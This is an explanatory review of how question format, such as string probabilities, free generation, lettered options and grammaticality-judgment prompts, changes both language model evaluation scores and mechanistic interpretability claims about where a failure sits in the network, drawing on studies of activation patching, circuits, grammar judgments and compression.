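# How prompt format and probing task change where a language model's failure is located

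## How a model's failure is assigned to a part of the model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable every possible next piece of text is. By repeating that step, it can answer questions, grade essays or continue a story. Researchers usually evaluate a model by asking it questions and scoring its replies. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of the field, look inside the network for the components that produce a particular reply, including a wrong one.

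Question format complicates both kinds of work. A model may fail a question in one form and pass it in another with the same content. A *format effect* is any such change in the score or in the internal activity. When the score depends on the format, the diagnosis may too. The same mistake can look like missing knowledge under one test and like trouble with answer letters under another. The difference matters for repairing the model, because training on more facts will not help if the model already had the fact but produced the wrong letter.

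### One question in four formats

Take the question "What color is a banana?" A researcher can put it to a model in at least four ways.

In *direct probability measurement*, the researcher doesn't ask the model a question, but checks which of two strings it gives the higher probability, such as "A banana is yellow" or "A banana is purple". The two strings should differ as little as possible, because shorter sentences and more common words also get higher probabilities, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

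In *free generation*, the model answers the question in its own words. "Yellow" is easy to score, but "Green at first, then yellow, then brown" is also a good answer, and the experimenter has to decide in advance whether to count it as correct.

*Lettered multiple choice* lists the options in the prompt (for example, A. grey, B. yellow, C. blue, D. pink), and only the letter B is correct. Often the researcher compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. This makes the test a *forced choice*, which means it has a fixed set of permitted answers.

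A *yes-or-no check* ("Is a banana yellow?") is also a forced choice. A model that tends to answer "yes" passes this item without any information about bananas, so the test also needs to include "Is a banana purple?"

| What the task requires | String probabilities | Free generation | Lettered options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the content | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Retrieving or computing the answer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
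| Selecting among options | no, the researcher compares | no | yes, among four | yes, one color to accept or reject |
| Binding the answer to a symbol | no | no | yes, to a letter | in part: a match becomes "yes" |
| Writing the required form | no | a word or a sentence | one letter | one word |

The rows describe steps in the task, but the network may merge some of them, run them in another order or skip one. A longer column also doesn't mean a harder test, because the lettered version includes the word "yellow" in the prompt, and a model that could not produce the word unaided may still pick it out.

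In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used color questions that don't require retrieval. Their prompts state the answer first ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"), so the model only has to copy it. Every model they tested wrote the right color 100% of the time, but some did poorly when the question came with four lettered options. Since these models could evidently read the prompt and copy the answer, Wiegreffe and colleagues attributed the errors to the format, where the only remaining step is *symbol binding*, linking an option's content to its letter. This reasoning works because the task is so simple; on a harder benchmark, a wrong letter could come from any of the sources in the table.

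### Competence, performance and task demands

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, a speaker's internal knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Applying the word "knowledge" to a neural network is contentious, and the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the two terms without it in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

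A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. Psychologists see many forms of the second problem when they test children and animals. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because a word from the other language interferes. An animal may fail to touch a mark on its body in front of a mirror, perhaps because it has no interest in removing marks. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost only to explain away successes.

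A *task demand* is whatever a test requires besides the ability under study. Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as a task demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of that ability. For instance, asking a model which of two numbered sentences is better English requires an explicit judgment and a number as well as sensitivity to grammar. Unequal demands also make comparisons unreliable. In one set of experiments on deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

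Researchers sometimes disagree only about whether a task demand is irrelevant to the ability being tested. One group reported that models match or surpass average human performance on letter-string puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Critics shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools. Looking inside the network will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the test was meant to measure. Without the condition that a task demand be independent of the tested ability, a defender could dismiss any failure as the result of a task demand.

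A model's competence can also stay hidden when the task has no extra demands. If the format requires an immediate single-letter answer, the model can't write out the intermediate steps that some problems need. Interference inside the network may also hide competence. In small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), memorized answers kept interfering with a general algorithm that had already formed.

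### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Olmo 7B Instruct, an openly available model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied closely, has 32 layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately.

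The *residual stream* connects these parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel. The token's vector enters the channel first, then every head and every MLP block reads from it, computes something and adds its result back. Because the results are summed, a component in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20 without going through anything in between.

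The model predicts the answer's first token using only its final state at the last prompt position, called the *decision token*. It multiplies this state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. In a lettered question about a banana's color, the decision token might be the colon after "The correct answer is". Information about "yellow" computed at earlier positions affects the answer letter only if attention heads move it to that colon, directly or through intermediate positions. A *localization* is a claim that a particular layer, position or component is responsible for a success or a failure.

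### Reading a state and changing it

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from internal states. For a state r it computes

p = σ(w · r + b),

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the property is "the option just read is the correct one". A researcher collects the states at the end of each option across many questions, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the states contain the information in a form a weighted sum can extract.

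*Vocabulary projection*, or the logit lens, multiplies a state from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final state, to rank the tokens it would predict so far. This needs no training. A state can hold information that the matrix does not yet turn into the right word, so an uninformative ranking at layer 20 does not rule out relevant information there.

Neither method interferes with the computation. *Activation patching* does, and it takes three runs:

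- The clean run uses, say, the banana question with "yellow" at B, and the model answers B.
- The corrupted run uses the same question with "yellow" moved to D, and the model answers D.
- The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run.

If the output moves back toward B, that activation carries something that matters for the difference. A recovery ratio says how much:

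recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

In an invented example, the score is the logit of B minus the logit of D, and it is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Replacing the decision token's state at layer 24 of the corrupted run with its state from the clean run raises the score to 2.5. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the difference between the runs. A patch with no effect gives a recovery of 0, and values below 0 or above 1 also occur.

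Recovery scores can be misleading to compare across formats because each is divided by the gap between the two prompts in that format. If the model barely separates the prompts in one format, with a gap of 1, a shift of 0.5 gives a recovery of 0.5. In a format with a gap of 6, the same shift gives a recovery of only 0.08. The choice of score also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer logit differences, but warn that a patch that merely damages the model also lowers the wrong answer's logit, which can look like a recovery.

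When a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may still be in the patched component. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, instead treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that needs both A and B in their clean state. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so this method finds only C. Copying in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, finds all three. If C needs only one of the two, the results are reversed. Networks also contain backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. In an earlier measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

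Wiegreffe and colleagues patch only between prompts that the model answers correctly, so their results describe how the model produces correct answers. Locating a failure requires a further inference, usually that the part that carries the answer when the model is right is the part that broke when it was wrong. That may be true, but the patching experiment has not tested it.

### Decodable information and used information

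*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) shows that probing and patching can give very different results. Wong and colleagues gave lettered science questions to two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and trained probes to identify which of the four options was the winner. In the middle layers, the probes did this with high accuracy at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer". The researchers then patched only the part of the state that the probe reads. Recovery was negligible at the line break but rose sharply at the opening bracket right before the letter, in places above 1.

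A reader would place the decision at the line break from the probe results alone, but at the bracket from the patching results alone. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models pick an option first and name its letter later. The probe by itself shows only that a classifier can extract the winner from the model's state at the line break. The network may never use this information, which could be a by-product or a correlate such as the prompt's surface format. Researchers try to rule out such correlates with control tasks. The negative patching result covers only the directions that the probe had found, so the network could be using the same information at the line break along other directions.

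Patching and vocabulary projection similarly point to different layers. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching the decision token identifies layer 24 as where the choice of letter arrives, whereas the projected scores of that letter rise most at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that information needs a couple of layers of processing before it raises the scores of particular tokens. Two papers using these different methods could therefore report different layers for the same behavior in the same model and both be right.

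### The contrast behind a localization

Patching finds the parts of a model that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark and recall its location. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model retrieves. The parts a researcher identifies as storing the fact therefore depend on which contrast they choose.

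In Olmo 7B Instruct, the layer that patching identified for lettered multiple-choice questions also depended on how the two prompts differed. It was layer 24 when the position of the correct option changed, and layer 29 when the position stayed the same but the symbols changed from A/B/C/D to 1/2/3/4. Wiegreffe and colleagues tentatively suggest that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

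Much of the patching literature uses another task, indirect object identification, in which the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". Sheng and Fu note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) that here, too, swapping the two names can make different attention heads appear necessary than altering the sentence template does. The model's behavior alone does not show whether this difference comes from the mechanism or from what each altered prompt leaves unchanged.

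Patching cannot find what two prompts have in common, which makes format effects harder to locate. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that makes the answer a country. Similarly, two lettered prompts both require a letter as the answer, so patching between them will miss the components that handle that requirement. Finding those components requires contrasting two formats, but the prompts then differ in length, wording and expected answer, so a positive result has several possible causes.

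### From single components to circuits

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts, and a large model can have billions of components to test. *Attribution patching* replaces the runs with an estimate. Write a for the activation in one run, a + δ for its value in the other, and M for the score. The true effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is

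∇M(a) · δ,

the slope of the score at a times the distance to the new value. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass through the network yield this estimate for all components at once.

Estimating a patch's effect from the slope can be inaccurate when the patch changes the activation a lot. If the score rises by 0.8 per unit at a and the patch moves the activation by 5 units, the estimate is 4, but the true effect may be only 1.5 if the curve flattens. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinearities in the later parts of the network that the change passes through, and little of it to the patched component itself. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also found that the errors were concentrated, with four components accounting for 80% of the test error in GPT-2, a small early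 model from OpenAI. A ranking can therefore be accurate overall but badly wrong about the one head a paper discusses.

Researchers assemble *circuits* from such rankings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The usual test keeps the circuit's activations and replaces all other activations, either with values from a corrupted prompt or with averages over many prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the resulting scores are highly sensitive to such choices. They also observe that both replacements remove only the information that varies across the prompts. If every prompt lists lettered options, the information that the answer should be a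 letter remains outside the circuit, so a circuit could pass the test without any of the components that process the format.

To compare two circuits, researchers commonly compute the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number of parts in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two circuits of 10 connections each that share 5 have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint ones 0.

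Partial overlap between two circuits depends on whether one counts components or connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), pairs of circuits for the same task overlap by 49 to 67% in their components but by only 4 to 6% in their connections. Overlap also has to be compared with the amount expected by chance, which makes even the higher figures less significant. For indirect object identification, the two circuits contain 68% and 73% of all components. Two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%, compared with the 64% measured.

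The choice of extraction method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods to build circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. We could therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of prompt format from a comparison that also changed the extraction method.

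Low overlap does not establish two mechanisms either. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. Connections from one circuit also worked for the other token groups, although the circuits looked specialized for rare or frequent tokens. A core common to most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) separates structural overlap, the share of connections that circuits have in common, from functional overlap. To measure functional overlap, a researcher runs the model on one task with only the connections from another task's circuit intact and checks how much of the original behavior remains. The same test can show that a question in a new format still uses the old circuit, even when the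 Jaccard figure is low.

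## Grammar: reading probabilities against asking for a judgment

"Every child has studied" is grammatical English, and "Every child have studied" is not. Two sentences that differ only in the feature under test form a *minimal pair*. A researcher can test a model on such a pair by directly measuring the probability it assigns to each sentence, or by using a *metalinguistic prompt*, which asks the model for a judgment about language, such as whether a sentence is good English.

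Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on the same items. They point out that a metalinguistic prompt tests both whether a model has learned a rule of grammar and whether it can report the result of applying it. Linguists were already citing failures on such prompts as evidence that models lack the rules.

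### One minimal pair under every method

For the direct measurement, the researcher adds up the log probability of each word given the words before it:

log P(S) = Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

Both sentences begin with "Every child", so the log probabilities of those words cancel when the researcher subtracts one sentence's total from the other's. The difference comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "has" and "have", and then to "studied" after each. If the model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 and "have" 0.001 (invented figures), the grammatical sentence is 30 times as probable as the other before "studied" is counted.

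| Method | What the model reads | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | each sentence, with no question | the "has" sentence is more probable |
| Yes-or-no question | one sentence, and whether it is good English | "Yes" leads for "has", "No" leads for "have" |
| Numbered comparison | both sentences, and which is better | the number of the "has" sentence leads |
| Open judgment | one sentence, and whether it is grammatically correct | the model writes yes for "has", no for "have" |
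| Two-key judgment | the same, with an instruction to answer C (correct) or N (not) | C for "has", N for "have" |

Hu and Levy used the first three methods. They worded each question in three ways: as a plain question, as an instruction to a writing assistant, and in a longer form that presents the sentence before asking about it. Judgments can also be ratings. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) had ChatGPT rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a 7-point scale, and choose between two sentences.

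How the answers are scored matters as much as how the question is worded. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for the "has" sentence and 0.80 for the ungrammatical "have" sentence. It fails the yes-or-no test because it accepts the ungrammatical sentence. But a researcher who compares the two probabilities would count the pair as a pass, because "Yes" was less likely for the ungrammatical sentence than for the grammatical one.

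### How agreement changes with the prompt

Hu and Levy tested three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models.

The models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items, and chose the more likely ending in 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow/interview". They also judged single sentences and compared two sentences, using 735 minimal pairs from two collections of syntax tests.

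Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as prompting. Every model that scored above chance was more accurate when it saw both sentences together, numbered, than when it judged a single sentence. In a small Mandarin trial, however, the prompts reached 80% accuracy on sentence comparisons and direct measurement only 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimized for English may benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

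They also checked whether the two methods agree item by item. The figures below are averages over the six models. A value of 1 means that a model's scores under the prompt rise and fall exactly with its direct scores, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

| Task | Plain question | Instruction | Longer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Choose between two words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
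| Judge one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compare two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement weakens as the task or the prompt moves further from plain next-word prediction. Wording clearly matters in the word tasks, where the plain question ends with the unfinished sentence, so the model answers by continuing it, much as it would with no question at all. Agreement drops in the longer form, which puts a question and the word "Answer:" between the unfinished sentence and the model's response. In the sentence tasks, every version ends with a question or an instruction about how to respond, and the wording makes almost no difference.

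The decline from task to task is harder to interpret. For word prediction, Hu and Levy correlated the probabilities of the correct word, which vary widely between easy and hard endings. For the other tasks they correlated differences between two options, so part of the drop may come from the change of measure. The averages also combine very different results across models. On sentence comparisons, text-curie-001 and the smallest Flan-T5 had correlations between 0 and −0.32, while the other four had correlations between 0.39 and 0.49. For those four, the correlation with direct measurement was higher when comparing two sentences than when judging one, although Hu and Levy rank comparison as further from direct measurement.

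### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Each model judged 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, ten times each, for a total of 2,400 answers across the three models. Accuracy was 59% for text-davinci-002, 56% for text-davinci-003 and 57% for ChatGPT. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

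The models answered "yes" 75% of the time, and text-davinci-003 89% of the time. Its accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers when they got the same sentence again. To see whether this instability was hiding better judgments, Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, but the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%. The 80 native speakers who took the same test did far better on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models are not sensitive to the violations that make those sentences ungrammatical.

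Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied by measuring probabilities directly in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They wrote a counterpart for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities within each pair. Model accuracy was at or near ceiling on every phenomenon except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another ("The rat the cat the dog chased bit ran away"). People scored only 47% on those sentences. The probability differences also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

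Hu and colleagues also noticed that people and models had done slightly different tasks. People pressed one of two keys, whereas the models replied in free text, which the researchers then coded. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the two-key instructions, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in all of them except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, outperformed the human participants.

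Text-davinci-003's probabilities ranked nearly all the pairs correctly, but its judgments stayed near chance even after a change in answer format removed its bias toward "yes". That bias therefore cannot fully explain its failure.

Leivada and her two coauthors objected to how this retest handled model replies that did not follow the instructions. Hu and colleagues had dropped one that contained neither answer letter, and counted another as correct because it ended in a stray "C" after an unrelated sentence. When all such replies were scored as errors, people were again more accurate than both davinci models. GPT-4 still did better than people, but the test sentences had been online before the retest, so it may have seen them in training.

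The two sides disagree about where knowledge ends and reporting begins. Hu and colleagues locate a model's knowledge of grammar in the probabilities it assigns to sentences. They treat knowing what "grammatically correct" means and giving the requested answer as separate skills, which people can have or lack regardless of how well they speak. Hu and Levy had earlier proposed the same division as a version of the competence-performance distinction for language models.

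Dentella and colleagues count the ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical as part of knowing the grammar. Someone who has learned that the past tense of "eat" is "ate" will reliably reject "eated", so a model that does not reject it has not learned the rule as a person does. On this view, little of the model's failure can be attributed to a separate problem with reporting what it knows. In their later reply, though, Leivada and her coauthors stressed that their conclusion covers only such judgments, and that they had never claimed models are bad at language in general.

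The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the division between competence and performance for language models. He argues that a tired person may recover from a slip with more time, but a model computes its next-word probabilities in full every time, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy answer that the probabilities after a metalinguistic question differ from those for the sentence alone, and that the relevant information may be present in one set and missing from the other.

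### Whether probability measures grammaticality

The critics' main objection is to comparing pairs. People in the original study judged one sentence at a time, while the direct measurement only required the model to rank two. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argue, a cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They found that the best possible cutoff in Hu and colleagues' probabilities classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the accuracies of the original judgments. In 13 open models, the best cutoffs reached 55 to 61%.

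The 2024 review *Language Models as Models of Language* treats the sentence pairs as sufficient evidence and concludes that the negative results from asking models for judgments "should be strongly qualified". It accepts that a single sentence may be simply grammatical or not, but argues that the strength of a model's preference within a pair can still carry graded information.

There is also a reason to expect cutoffs to fail even in a model that follows the rules of grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a string's probability as a mixture of how likely people are to express a given message and how likely that message is to come out as that string, errors included:

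P(string) = Σ P(message) × P(string | message).

Its example uses strings such as "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People talk about one moon much more often than about several. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of messages are about one moon and 2% are about several, and that a writer picks the wrong verb form 5% of the time. The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" has a probability of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, while the grammatical "The moons emerge" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. Because the ungrammatical string is more probable, no probability cutoff can reject it and accept the grammatical one. Comparing two strings with the same message does give the right ranking, since "The moons emerges" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, well below the 0.019 for "The moons emerge".

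The poor cutoffs therefore show that the probability of a single sentence does not directly reveal whether it is grammatical, not that the models lack grammatical information. Dentella and colleagues asked for judgments of single sentences. The critics count the need for a matched sentence as a difference between models and people. They also suggest that models may assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences simply because such sentences are more common in the training text. Matching the other words in the pair controls for part of this effect, but "every child has" is more common than "every child have" precisely because it is grammatical.

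Researchers can also test for the influence of probability inside the network. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. With this training, a probe's accuracy on new sentences should fall to chance if it had relied on probability, but should fall only slightly if it detects grammaticality. Even if accuracy held up, that wouldn't show whether the model uses the information when someone asks it for a judgment.

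### Whether answers about language reflect the model's own probabilities

The dispute involved models from one company, several of them already old when it began. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts, five showing both sentences in a pair and three showing one at a time. Even for the single-sentence prompts, they scored each model on the difference between its judgments of the two sentences, so a general bias toward accepting sentences could not by itself produce a failure.

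All the models performed above chance with both methods. Models below 70 billion parameters did better with direct measurement, but larger ones did better when prompted, so Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods does not hold for large models.

The methods still disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two accurate methods would reach by chance:

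κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between the two methods was around 0.25. If each method gets 85% of pairs right, for example, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to an observed agreement of about 0.81. The model's probabilities would then correctly rank nearly two thirds of the pairs it gets wrong when prompted.

The remaining agreement might mean that the model uses its own probabilities when it answers, or only that both methods tend to find the right answer. Song and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing models. If a model uses its own probabilities, its prompted answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a very similar model. The most similar models they compared were OLMo models trained on the same data in a different order.

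Song and colleagues found that a model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models about as well as its own. On the 294 pairs that at least some models got wrong, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. The researchers conclude that models' answers to prompts reflect real knowledge about language, but that this knowledge is distinct from the knowledge models use to assign probabilities.

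Binder and colleagues had found signs of self-knowledge in *Looking Inward* (2024), where models could predict their own behavior better than other models could predict it. But they had first trained the models to make such predictions, and the advantage did not extend to predicting whether a hint would sway the model's answer. Song and colleagues used no such training, and they suspect that the earlier comparison did not control well enough for similarity between models.

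Their null result has limits. The strictest comparison needed training runs that saw the data in different orders, which were available only for OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so it covers none of the large models that did better when prompted. Two nearly identical models also leave little room for either to predict itself better than the other. All 21 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test can't be run on most closed models because it needs token probabilities. OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models in 2023, two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

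### What a failed judgment establishes

A failed judgment prompt alone does not show that a model lacks the relevant grammatical knowledge. A model can fail the judgment while its probabilities still favor the grammatical sentence in a matched pair, as text-davinci-003 did on most of the disputed materials. The critics' objections do not undermine this conclusion, because it does not require probability to be a full measure of grammaticality. The failure still matters to anyone who wants the model to proofread single sentences.

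Hu and Levy, Dentella and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all worked from outputs alone, so calling the failure one of reporting does not locate it in the network. The model may compute the relevant contrast while reading the sentence and lose it before answering, or it may never compute it in a usable form when the sentence appears inside a question.

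## Producing an answer against choosing one, in small and damaged models

In Song and colleagues' grammar tests, only models below 70 billion parameters did worse when asked for a judgment. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) had already proposed a general reason, drawn from developmental psychology, why asking lowers small models' performance more. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank predicted that extra task demands would likewise reduce the performance of small or briefly trained models more than that of large ones.

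### The demand gap in small models

Hu and Frank compared a more demanding and a less demanding method on four tasks. For two reasoning tasks, they compared production, in which the model writes its answer, with forced choice, in which the researcher compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers. One reasoning task was completing patterns in grids of digits. The other was answering trick questions, such as "A coat and a chair cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much does the coat cost?" The answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting. For the other two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, they compared a metalinguistic prompt with direct measurement.

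Production and forced choice use the same probabilities in different ways. Suppose a small model gives "$13" a probability of 0.20, "$1.50" 0.10 and "$3" 0.06 (invented figures). When it has to produce an answer, it writes "$13" and fails. But it passes a forced choice between the correct answer, "$1.50", and the tempting one, "$3", because it gives "$1.50" the higher probability.

The models were 13 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All are now old. Hu and Frank measured the *demand gap* on three of the tasks as a difference in log odds, where a is the accuracy under each method:

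gap = log[a_low / (1 − a_low)] − log[a_high / (1 − a_high)].

The gap tended to be smaller in larger models. This effect was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions, though the Pythia family mostly did not show it. In OLMo 7B, tested at ten points during its training, direct predictions of the last word levelled off early, while prompted predictions kept improving for much longer.

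Testing whether a model can produce an answer, rather than choose it from a list, can distort claims about the scale at which an ability appears. If the answer is five tokens long, a small model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.6 writes the whole answer 8% of the time, and a larger model that gives each one 0.9 writes it 59% of the time. The ability seems to appear somewhere between the two sizes, although the small model may already prefer the correct answer to every listed alternative.

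The production results are weaker evidence than they look, because the two methods have different chance levels. A model with no ability scores about 50% when choosing between two answers and close to 0% when writing one. This creates a large demand gap that shrinks as production improves, whether or not the model had any hidden ability. On the trick questions, the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but mostly favored odd answers that were neither, while the larger models preferred the tempting one. This pattern doesn't look like a masked ability. The grammar task avoids the problem of different chance levels because both methods have the model choose between two sentences.

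Direct measurement can also impose its own demands. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 recent models on where emphasis belongs. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Small models again did better under direct measurement. But Gemma 4 31B picked the right sentence up to 95% of the time when asked to choose between the two, far more often than it gave that sentence the higher probability. Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of such sentences noisy. When random symbols replaced the capitals and bold type, direct measurement lost more accuracy than forced-choice prompting, as this explanation predicts.

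*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports the gap in Gemma 3 models after post-training as well as before, mainly in languages with plentiful training text.

### Damaging a model and changing the answer format

A large model can also lose abilities after training, for instance when a company compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks, including sums, capital cities and standard benchmarks. They posed every task in four formats.

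| Format | What the model must do | A pass, for the capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | nothing; the researcher compares the probabilities of the candidates | "Canberra" is the most probable candidate |
| ANSWER | write the answer alone | Canberra |
| JSON | write it in a notation that programs read | {"answer": "Canberra"} |
| TWICE | write it twice, separated by a comma | Canberra, Canberra |

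CHOOSE uses the same prompt as ANSWER, so the two differ only in whether the model has to write anything. In the benchmark tasks that list lettered options, the model has to write a letter for ANSWER.

Four kinds of damage were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing some units inside MLP blocks, and removing whole layers. The other three were compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT remove the weights they estimate to matter least, and GPTQ stores each weight with fewer bits.

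To compare tasks with different chance levels, Wang and Bagci rescaled each score so that chance is 0 and the undamaged model is 1:

c(d) = (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ),

where a(d) is the accuracy at damage level d and κ is the chance level. A model that falls from 85% to 55% on a four-option test has a rescaled score of 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. They then fitted the curve

c(d) ≈ exp(−n · h(d)),

in which h(d) is the strength of the damage, shared by all tasks and formats, and n is the *fragility exponent* of one task in one format. A larger n means an earlier failure.

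Under random damage, the typical exponent was 1.5 times as large for ANSWER as for CHOOSE, 2.5 times for JSON and 8 times for TWICE. Damage that leaves CHOOSE with 80% of its rescaled score would leave ANSWER with about 72%, JSON with 57% and TWICE with 17%. Compression gave similar ratios of 1.4, 2.1 and 6.5. On average, switching from CHOOSE to TWICE reduced a model's ability more than switching from the most securely held quarter of the tasks to the least securely held quarter.

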